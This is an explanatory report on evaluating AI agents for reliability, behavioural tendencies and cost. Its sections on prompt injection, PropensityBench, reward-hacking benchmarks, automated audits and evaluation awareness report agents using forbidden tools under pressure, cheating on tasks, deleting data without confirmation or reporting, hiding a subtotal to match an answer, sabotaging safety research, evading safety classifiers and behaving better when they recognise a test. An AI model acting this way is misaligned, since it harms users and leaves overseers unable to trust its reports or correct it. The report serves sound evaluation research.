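| Predictability | Brier score | Both of the above together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How minor the violations are when they occur |

The two metrics for actions can give very different results. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays the refund in one run. In the next, it checks the policy, looks up the order and pays the refund. It scores 1 for its choice of actions, because both runs contain the same three, but 1/3 for their order, because only the last action is in the same position.

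OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

The researchers ran each agent on every task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They used GPT-4o to reword every task in five ways, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and time formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used a model to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

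The researchers averaged consistency, robustness and the Brier score into an overall reliability score. They left safety out so that good results elsewhere couldn't hide a rare disaster.

### Small gains over 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of tokens and compute varied widely, especially on GAIA.

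The overall gain was small partly because some scores had little room to rise. Most models already handled faults and changed formats well, and the metrics for these two abilities make up two-ninths of the overall score. The result is therefore better evidence that the remaining weaknesses persist than that developers have made no progress on reliability.

One of these weaknesses is sensitivity to wording. On GAIA, several models that handled broken tools well lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Most leading models were more robust to rewording on τ-bench, possibly because an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

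Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating how often they would fail, but not at identifying which tasks they would fail. A company that wanted to send only those tasks to a person would have gained little from using the newer models. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

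Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. Another likely reason is that outcome consistency also gives a high score to a model that fails a task every time. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed them on every run. High consistency in a small model is therefore a good sign only if the model is also accurate.

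### Limits of the study

The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the τ-bench results come from only 26 airline tasks. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on 26 tasks can be as large as 9 points, so small differences between models on τ-bench are hard to trust. The researchers also used only one scaffold per benchmark.

Setting the temperature to zero removes one source of variation, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than they were in the study. Users can't change this setting on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so these models ran at their default temperature. They were still more reliable on average than other models, though they led by less in reliability than in accuracy.

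Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident, because it gets marked wrong after confidently giving the right answer. Nearly every agent had better predictability on the 26 verified airline tasks than on all 50, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. The safety results also depend on a model judge.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of several well-known failures, such as Replit's AI assistant deleting a production database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight rather than a result of their tests.

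### Will better models make reliability redundant?

As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy would be enough for a model that never failed, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

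The objection is stronger for tasks that models have nearly mastered, because higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency on a given set of tasks. If an agent's average accuracy is 70%, its pass^5 can be anywhere from 17% to 70%, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. At 99%, the range is only 95% to 99%. But as accuracy improves, people may give agents longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

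How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether anyone checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate a 10% error rate, but a shop that lets an agent pay refunds unsupervised may not be able to. Consistency isn't always desirable, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time, for example, would score very well on consistency but wouldn't be very useful.

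### Humanity's First Exam

Even models that get nearly every easy question right can be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. Its main metric is family pass^4, which requires a model to answer all four questions correctly in each of four runs, or 16 correct answers in total. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

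A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The top models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families. The same five models all scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient score, which gives credit for success within four tries. This means they fail mostly because they use an ability inconsistently, not because they lack it. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

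Most of the remaining weakness is in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors in text and symbols. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, so a company that uses a model only for text should look at the text results separately. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private to limit contamination.

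The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions where a failure would look absurd for such a capable system. This works well for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't produce a random sample of what people ask. The benchmark also leaves out tools and longer tasks, so it doesn't measure how often an agent will make similar mistakes on such work.

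### Prompt injection

Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. An agent that copes well with accidental problems, such as typos and broken tools, may still be easy to attack, because an attacker searches for the input that will do the most damage. Making a system more resistant to attack can also reduce its accuracy.

Prompt injection is one of the main threats to agents. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and if the attack succeeds, the agent follows them as if they had come from its user. For example, the shop's agent might open an email whose hidden text tells it to send a stranger the customer's address. The user is usually a victim of the attack, unlike in the jailbreaks described earlier, where the user tries to make the model break its rules.

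As with jailbreaks, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the relevant figure is the attacker's pass@k, and the defender has to meet a pass^k requirement by resisting every attempt. In its July system card, Anthropic reported an attacker's chance of success within 1 and 15 attempts, using attacks from a test built with Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
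|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

An attacker was therefore less likely to succeed against Opus 5 in 15 attempts than against GPT-5.6 Sol in one. Anthropic ran the comparison, but the conditions probably didn't favour its models, because it tested them without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

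These attempts aren't independent either. If they were, a 3.1% chance per attempt would become 38% after 15 attempts, almost twice the measured rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a separate test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was almost the same, 0.54%, but all the successes were in one of 14 scenarios, which leaves the developer one weak spot to investigate instead of many. Adding probes, which check incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, reduced the coding figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 of 40 scenarios.

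Results for one kind of task may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

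The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker's situation. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely, so 200 tries against a known target is a harsh test. But if an attack works on a widely used model, a single web page with hidden instructions may be enough to compromise many users whose agents read it.

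Claude models score near the maximum on most public tests of prompt injection. Anthropic warns that a model can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also tests with attackers that adapt to the model's responses. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card. But when users themselves made malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model compared.

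## How are a system's behavioural tendencies measured?

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it could take several actions. Suppose the shop's payment tool works whether or not the refund agent has checked the customer's identity, so the agent can either do the check or skip it. One of the agent's propensities is how often it skips the check when the customer is angry and the queue is long. We couldn't learn this from a perfect score on a test of identity checks.

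Whether a propensity is good or bad often depends on what the shop wants, as with offering store credit before cash. Propensities also vary with the situation. An agent that never skips the check on a quiet day may often skip it on a busy one. A propensity score is therefore a rate over particular situations, and the same model may have a very different rate in others.

Evaluators mainly use four methods. They ask the model about itself, compare its responses to prompts that differ in one feature, stage situations in which an agent has to choose, or have a second model probe the first and a judge score the transcripts.

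### Questionnaires and interviews

In a personality or values questionnaire, the model rates how strongly it agrees with statements such as "I follow rules even when they are inconvenient". The test is easy to run, and every model gets the same items. But the answers can depend heavily on the format, as Chatterjee found with the Political Compass Test.

Interviews depend less on any one wording. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote 41 questions about the model's own circumstances, and automated interviewers asked each one in about 25 conversations, with varying styles and follow-ups. The model's average rating of its feelings about its situation was 4.66 on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). Ratings differed by only 0.58 points between interviewers who pushed for positive answers and those who pushed for negative ones.

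The model's estimate of the chance that its own interests matter morally was less stable. It averaged 41% in the automated interviews, but ranged from 15% to 35% in three longer interviews where the model could read internal documents and question a researcher.

Even a stable answer may not predict what a model does. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could finish a task by using a forbidden tool. On average, the models called the tool unsafe more than 99% of the time, yet under pressure they used it in 46.9% of scenarios. Nearly all the models gave the same answer, so their answers couldn't have distinguished o4-mini, which used the tool in 15.8% of scenarios, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used it in 79.0%. This is only indirect evidence about personality questionnaires, because the models were judging a tool rather than describing their own character,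 but it is a good reason to check any self-description against behaviour.

### Matched prompts and sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Evaluators can measure it by asking the same question with and without a sentence that gives the user's opinion. Suppose a model answers 450 factual questions correctly. The evaluators ask them again, adding that the user favours a particular wrong answer, and the model switches to that answer 54 times (12%). Because a model's answers also vary from run to run, the evaluators repeat the original questions without the opinion. If 9 answers (2%) still change to the wrong answer the user had favoured, the user's opinion accounts for about 10 of the 12 percentage points.

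As in the name-swap audits, the testers know what caused the difference. But a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, so the testers also need questions where the model's first answer is wrong and the user corrects it.

Definitions of sycophancy differ too. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 counts unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a gushing but accurate reply could be sycophantic under this definition and still pass the factual test. Gray Swan gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy score of 17.0%, which can't be compared with scores from tests that define sycophancy differently.

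### False beliefs and lies

Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, when the policy allows only 30. The agent may have misread the policy, or it may have read it correctly but given the wrong figure because it was instructed to close the sale. An accuracy test marks the answer wrong in either case. To distinguish them, an honesty test also needs to measure what the model holds to be true.

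MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, compares the belief that a model states when asked for it with what it says when the user or the system prompt pushes it to say something else. The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict its own stated belief. In the refund example, there are four possible results:

| Stated belief | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
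|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| 30 days | 60 days | No | No |
| 60 days | 60 days | No | Yes |
| 60 days | 30 days | Yes | No |

On 904 MASK prompts, Opus 5 contradicted itself slightly more often than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models Anthropic compared.

A model might misreport its beliefs, but its written reasoning can provide further evidence. In one case, Opus 5 calculated an answer of $3,300 to a multiple-choice question, found that this wasn't among the options, and guessed that the expected answer was $3,600. According to its reasoning, it left a subtotal out of its reply because the figures wouldn't have matched the option it chose. This is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a wrong answer alone. But models don't always write down what influences their answers, so reasoning that shows no sign of dishonesty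 is weaker evidence of honesty.

### PropensityBench

Sehwag and colleagues built 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. In each scenario, an agent has a task, such as getting access to system logs, and two tools meant to accomplish it. Its instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would cause. The tools are simulated, so a model doesn't need dangerous skills to choose the harmful one.

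The permitted tool always fails, with an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying software. The agent can try again, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it gets a message that raises the pressure, perhaps with a closer deadline or a more senior sender. The agent can get up to 12 of these messages, and it has up to 12 turns before the first one and after each one. Every scenario has six versions, for a total of 5,874 tasks, and each version applies a different kind of pressure: time, money, threats to the agent, offers of power, scarce resources or weakening oversight.

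The main metric is

PropensityScore = scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool / all scenarios

The researchers calculate this for each of the four domains and average the results. Without pressure, most models scored low (about 2.2% for OpenAI's o3, for example), although the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 57.8%. With the full sequence of messages, the average was the 46.9% mentioned above.

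A scenario counts towards the 46.9% if the model uses the tool even once, so the figure isn't the chance of misbehaviour in any one decision. An agent with an independent 5% chance of using the tool at each of the 13 stages would use it at least once in 49% of scenarios. Small chances adding up over the stages can't fully explain the result, however, because the researchers found that models often gave in as soon as the pressure began.

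The researchers also gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, without changing what the tools did or the warnings about them. For example, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, so much of its apparent caution was a reaction to the tools' names.

General quality and safe choices were only weakly correlated (about 0.10), so a buyer couldn't assume that a more capable model was safer.

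PropensityBench's scenarios are artificial in ways that probably raise the scores. A real agent whose tool kept failing could usually ask a person for help, but the agents tested got only an automatic acknowledgement of their messages. Language models wrote the scenarios, although human reviewers checked them for realism and coherence. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models under stress than for estimating how often they would misbehave in an ordinary job. The models it tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

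### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's benchmark for reward hacking measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

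The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines results from Gray Swan's tracker with figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the benchmark.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
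| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but small differences are harder to interpret. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's problem by not using it for that kind of task.

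The choice of scenarios also affects how models compare. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark that was still in development.

Instructions can reduce cheating without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. When the prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also inflated the performance scores. Under the ordinary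 prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately.

An agent's tendency to cheat can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated too. The rate was 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' submissions, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave in a team.

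### Automated behavioural audits

Staged scenarios reveal only the behaviour their designers thought to test. In an automated audit, a second model, called the investigator, can improvise scenarios. It plays the user, writes the system prompt, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts.

Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 in July started from about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. It used each description twice, for about 3,200 investigations per model. Some gave the model real tools on isolated computers, and 163 continued real work sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. A Mythos model and a version of Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards conducted the investigations. Claude Mythos 5 then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including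 sycophancy, self-preservation, reckless use of tools and warmth.

Opus 5 showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It also cooperated less with misuse than any other model tested. But it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 and was slightly more condescending than the other models. In one transcript, Opus 5 received a reminder to get confirmation in the current turn before deleting any data. It reasoned that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough and deleted 120 jobs.

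The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. As Anthropic itself notes, a low average may therefore just mean that few scenarios gave the model a chance to misbehave in that way.

The investigators, the judge and the audited model also all came from Anthropic. They may share blind spots, and a judge won't flag behaviour it classifies as normal. Outside testing helps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started Opus 5 partway through work in which it appeared to be sabotaging AI safety research already. It actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. But the institute tested only this kind of sabotage, in a limited range of scenarios. Anthropic's audit barely covered agents working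 together, which Vaid's results suggest is a serious gap. The company plans to add such settings.

### When a model recognises the test

These methods can mislead if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. A model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, called evaluation awareness, can also affect performance scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

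The simplest way to estimate a model's awareness of being tested is to count the runs in which its output mentions that it may be in a test. Opus 5 did this in 9.8% of runs in one of the UK institute's tests and 2.8% in another. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The institute also asked models to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time and Mythos 5 was right 88% of the time.

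Researchers can also look inside the model. Anthropic uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In an expense-auditing task that never mentioned grading, the descriptions included "the grader likely won't care" as Opus 5 decided to count a receipt twice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that such descriptions linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. These figures depend on the translation tool and a judge model.

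The post's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. As a rough calculation, suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and awareness shaped a choice in 43% of them. If awareness prevented all misbehaviour in those transcripts, the rate in the rest would be 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. The audit would then understate the rate of misbehaviour by less than half, provided that the model would have misbehaved equally often in both sets of transcripts without awareness.

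A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, notes that the model voiced suspicion most clearly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to hint at testing. The audit may therefore be least informative about extreme scenarios, where misbehaviour would do the most harm.

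A better approach is to change the model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice describes an experiment that added one line identifying the model's environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. In a task designed to tempt the model to cheat, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the added line, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A recognisable test could therefore understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. This result comes from one environment in a study that took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have acted partly as a hint to behave well.

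Anthropic has tried the opposite, suppressing a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts and had limited effects on other evaluations, according to the company's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Without the suppression, the model may have behaved better because it suspected a test, in which case the audit was too favourable. But suspicion could also help the model recognise misuse, and would then do so in real use too.

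Awareness also complicates comparisons between models, since a new model may score better only because it recognises more tests. In Anthropic's audit, the models that Opus 5 outperformed mentioned testing more often than it did, so stated awareness doesn't explain its better scores, though unstated awareness could. The UK institute says it can't be confident that good results in its tests reflect how models behave in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

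Evaluators can make tests more realistic, as the institute did, or monitor real use. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found the model trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This evidence depends much less on whether a simulation is convincing. However, the figure includes only detected attempts, and ordinary work rarely gives a model a good opportunity to sabotage safety research.

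## How is cost measured?

A cost evaluation measures the resources needed to do a task with an AI system. Money is one of several resources evaluators can count.

| Cost | Usual unit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tokens per task | The provider's usage log |
| Money | Dollars per task | Token counts and a price list |
| Time | Minutes from request to result | A clock |
| Energy, water and carbon | Watt-hours, millilitres, grams | Meters in the data center, or a model |
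| Human checking | Minutes of staff time | Timing the reviewers |
| Ethical costs | No agreed unit | Mostly nobody records them |

Even studies of AI's energy use seldom report other environmental costs. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use, and only four came with a figure for water and three with one for carbon. Burden and colleagues noted that evaluation papers rarely mention ethical costs, such as the treatment of data workers.

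### The price of a run

An agent usually sends the model its whole history with every call, so the model has to process the same text many times. Caching makes this cheaper. The provider stores its work on the earlier text, typically charges a little extra for storing it, and then charges much less each time the agent reuses it. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a model call as

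C = (I − R − W)p<sub>I</sub> + Rp<sub>R</sub> + Wp<sub>W</sub> + Op<sub>O</sub>

Here I is the total number of input tokens, R is the number of those that the model reads from the cache, W is the number it writes to the cache, and O is the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of one token of that kind. The cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its calls.

Suppose a run uses 200,000 input tokens, of which 150,000 come from the cache and 20,000 go into it, and produces 10,000 output tokens.

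| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncached input | 30,000 | $3.00 | $0.090 |
| Cache reads | 150,000 | $0.30 | $0.045 |
| Cache writes | 20,000 | $3.75 | $0.075 |
| Output | 10,000 | $15.00 | $0.150 |
| Total | 210,000 | | $0.36 |

Without caching, all 200,000 input tokens would cost $3 per million, and the run would cost $0.75.

This calculation is easy to get wrong because I already includes the cached tokens. A program that charged the full price for all 200,000 input tokens and then added the cache charges would report $0.87, more than twice the true cost. The error grows with the share of cached tokens, which can be very high in real coding sessions. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that cache reads made up 94.8% of all tokens. At the prices above, counting cache reads twice gives a price of $3.30 per million tokens, 11 times the correct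 $0.30.

The formula covers only what the model's provider charges, not hosting, other paid tools or the time people spend reviewing the work. The cost of one run also doesn't reliably predict the cost of the next. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the cost of the same task typically varied by about a quarter between runs.

### Cost per success

Failed attempts cost money too, so a buyer may care more about the cost of each success:

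cost per success = total cost / number of successes = average cost per attempt / success rate

If the run above succeeds 60% of the time, each success costs $0.36/0.6, or $0.60.

The system with the lowest cost per success isn't always the cheapest overall. In Sadon and colleagues' test, each correct task cost $0.73 with Nova Pro ($22 for 30) and $1.42 with GPT-6 Astra ($125 for 88). But Nova Pro failed on 92 of its answered runs and Astra on 35. If redoing each failed task costs $5, the totals become $482 for Nova Pro and $300 for Astra. Astra is cheaper when a failure costs more than about $1.80. In most office work, a failure would cost more than that, even before counting the time needed to find out which tasks had failed.

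Cost per success also depends on how much the evaluators let an agent spend. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, sets a spending limit for each run and plots the success rate against spending up to that limit. Buyers can use the curve to find the success rate at their own budget. But the agents weren't told about the budget, so the results at low spending levels only show how much they had finished by that point. An agent told to work within a smaller budget might do better.

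### Plotting accuracy against cost

Evaluators can plot each agent's accuracy against its cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for these plots in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), when papers on new agents seldom gave cost as a headline result. Their main argument was that developers can raise accuracy by spending more. If a program can check its own answers, it can keep trying until one passes. The accuracy of AlphaCode, an early coding system, rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy therefore rewards spending as well as good design.

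The researchers retested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. One of these, called "warming", reran the model up to four times if its code failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from the best agent's. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more.

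The right unit of cost depends on the purpose. The same paper recommends that researchers avoid dollars when comparing model designs, because prices change over time and large companies can run models more cheaply. Buyers should use dollars, because technical substitutes such as parameter counts can mislead them. In June 2024, for example, one hosting service charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models have about the same number of active parameters (those used to process each token).

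Buyers also need to separate one-off costs from the cost of each task. In another experiment, the researchers paid upfront to tune an agent's prompts and settings, which cut its cost per task by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of tuning after 1,350 tasks.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) applied this approach on a much larger scale. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. HAL plots accuracy against both dollars and tokens, which can lead to different conclusions because token prices differ so much. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy, and in most of the comparisons, setting a model to reason harder lowered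 it.

On one of the science benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. If o4-mini costs $1 per task and GPT-5 costs $5, then on 100 tasks o4-mini gets 27 successes for $100, or $3.70 each. GPT-5 gets three more successes for an extra $400, or $133 for each extra success. A three-point gap could easily be luck, so the buyer should first check whether it is real. If it is, whether the extra successes are worth $133 each depends on the work.

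### A fivefold difference in price

Srinivasan and Menzies studied this problem using HAL's public logs. They recalculated costs from the recorded tokens at standard prices and kept seven benchmarks with complete enough data, covering 262 runs. A run here is one agent's attempt at a whole benchmark.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified Mini, in which agents fix real bugs in software projects. The 34 runs had 48 tasks in common. The most accurate run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16, a fifth as much, and solved seven fewer tasks, which lowered its accuracy by 14.6 percentage points. This difference was statistically unresolved, meaning the data couldn't rule out that the two agents were equally good.

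The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two agents had different results. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that six such tasks would all favour the same agent is 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 3.1%, which is below the usual significance threshold of 5%. With five tasks it is 6.3%, so an agent has to lead by at least six tasks, or 12.5 percentage points on a 48-task benchmark.

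A lead of seven tasks is statistically significant only if the leading agent solved nearly all the tasks that just one of the two agents solved. If it solved ten tasks that the other missed, and missed three that the other solved, it would still lead by seven, but two equally good agents would produce a result at least this lopsided about 9% of the time. Srinivasan and Menzies also made the test stricter to allow for the number of pairs they compared.

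They then looked at each benchmark's accuracy-cost frontier, the runs that no cheaper run matched or beat on accuracy. Each step along the frontier is a move to the next more expensive and more accurate run. Of the 35 steps on the seven benchmarks, 27 were unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Unresolved steps | Smallest detectable gap, in points | Gap detected 80% of the time, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
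| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| USACO | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| SciCode | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| GAIA | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

The last two columns assume a single comparison, without the stricter threshold. USACO, the benchmark with the most tasks, is the only one on which every step was resolved. On AssistantBench, the best and worst runs were only 15.2 points apart, so the test couldn't have distinguished any pair of runs.

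Failing to detect a difference between two agents isn't evidence that they are equally good. On SWE-bench, the test detects a true gap 80% of the time only if the gap is at least 20.7 points, so it would often miss a gap of 15 points. To show that two agents are nearly equal, evaluators need an interval for the gap that excludes large differences. Srinivasan and Menzies calculated 90% intervals for the gap between each pair of SWE-bench runs, and only 4.8% of these intervals fell entirely within 10 points of zero.

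The more expensive agent is still more likely to be the better one, although its lead is probably exaggerated because its score is the highest of 34 noisy scores. If the gap is real, its seven extra fixes cost an additional $136.62, or about $19.50 each. Many companies would pay this for a bug fix that would otherwise take a programmer an hour. A team with thousands of bugs should probably test both agents on a larger sample of its own bugs before choosing.

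### Errors in published costs

The costs on a leaderboard can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies compared the costs published on the HAL leaderboard with their own figures for 333 runs. The typical published cost was accurate, with a median ratio of 1.00, but for one run in 20 HAL's figure was about five or more times theirs. The largest error was in a separate 50-task run, which HAL listed at $489.29, 11.7 times the researchers' figure of $41.76. HAL listed another run at $1,789.67, while the researchers put it at $180.13. Judging by the logs of these two runs, HAL seems to have counted cached tokens twice.

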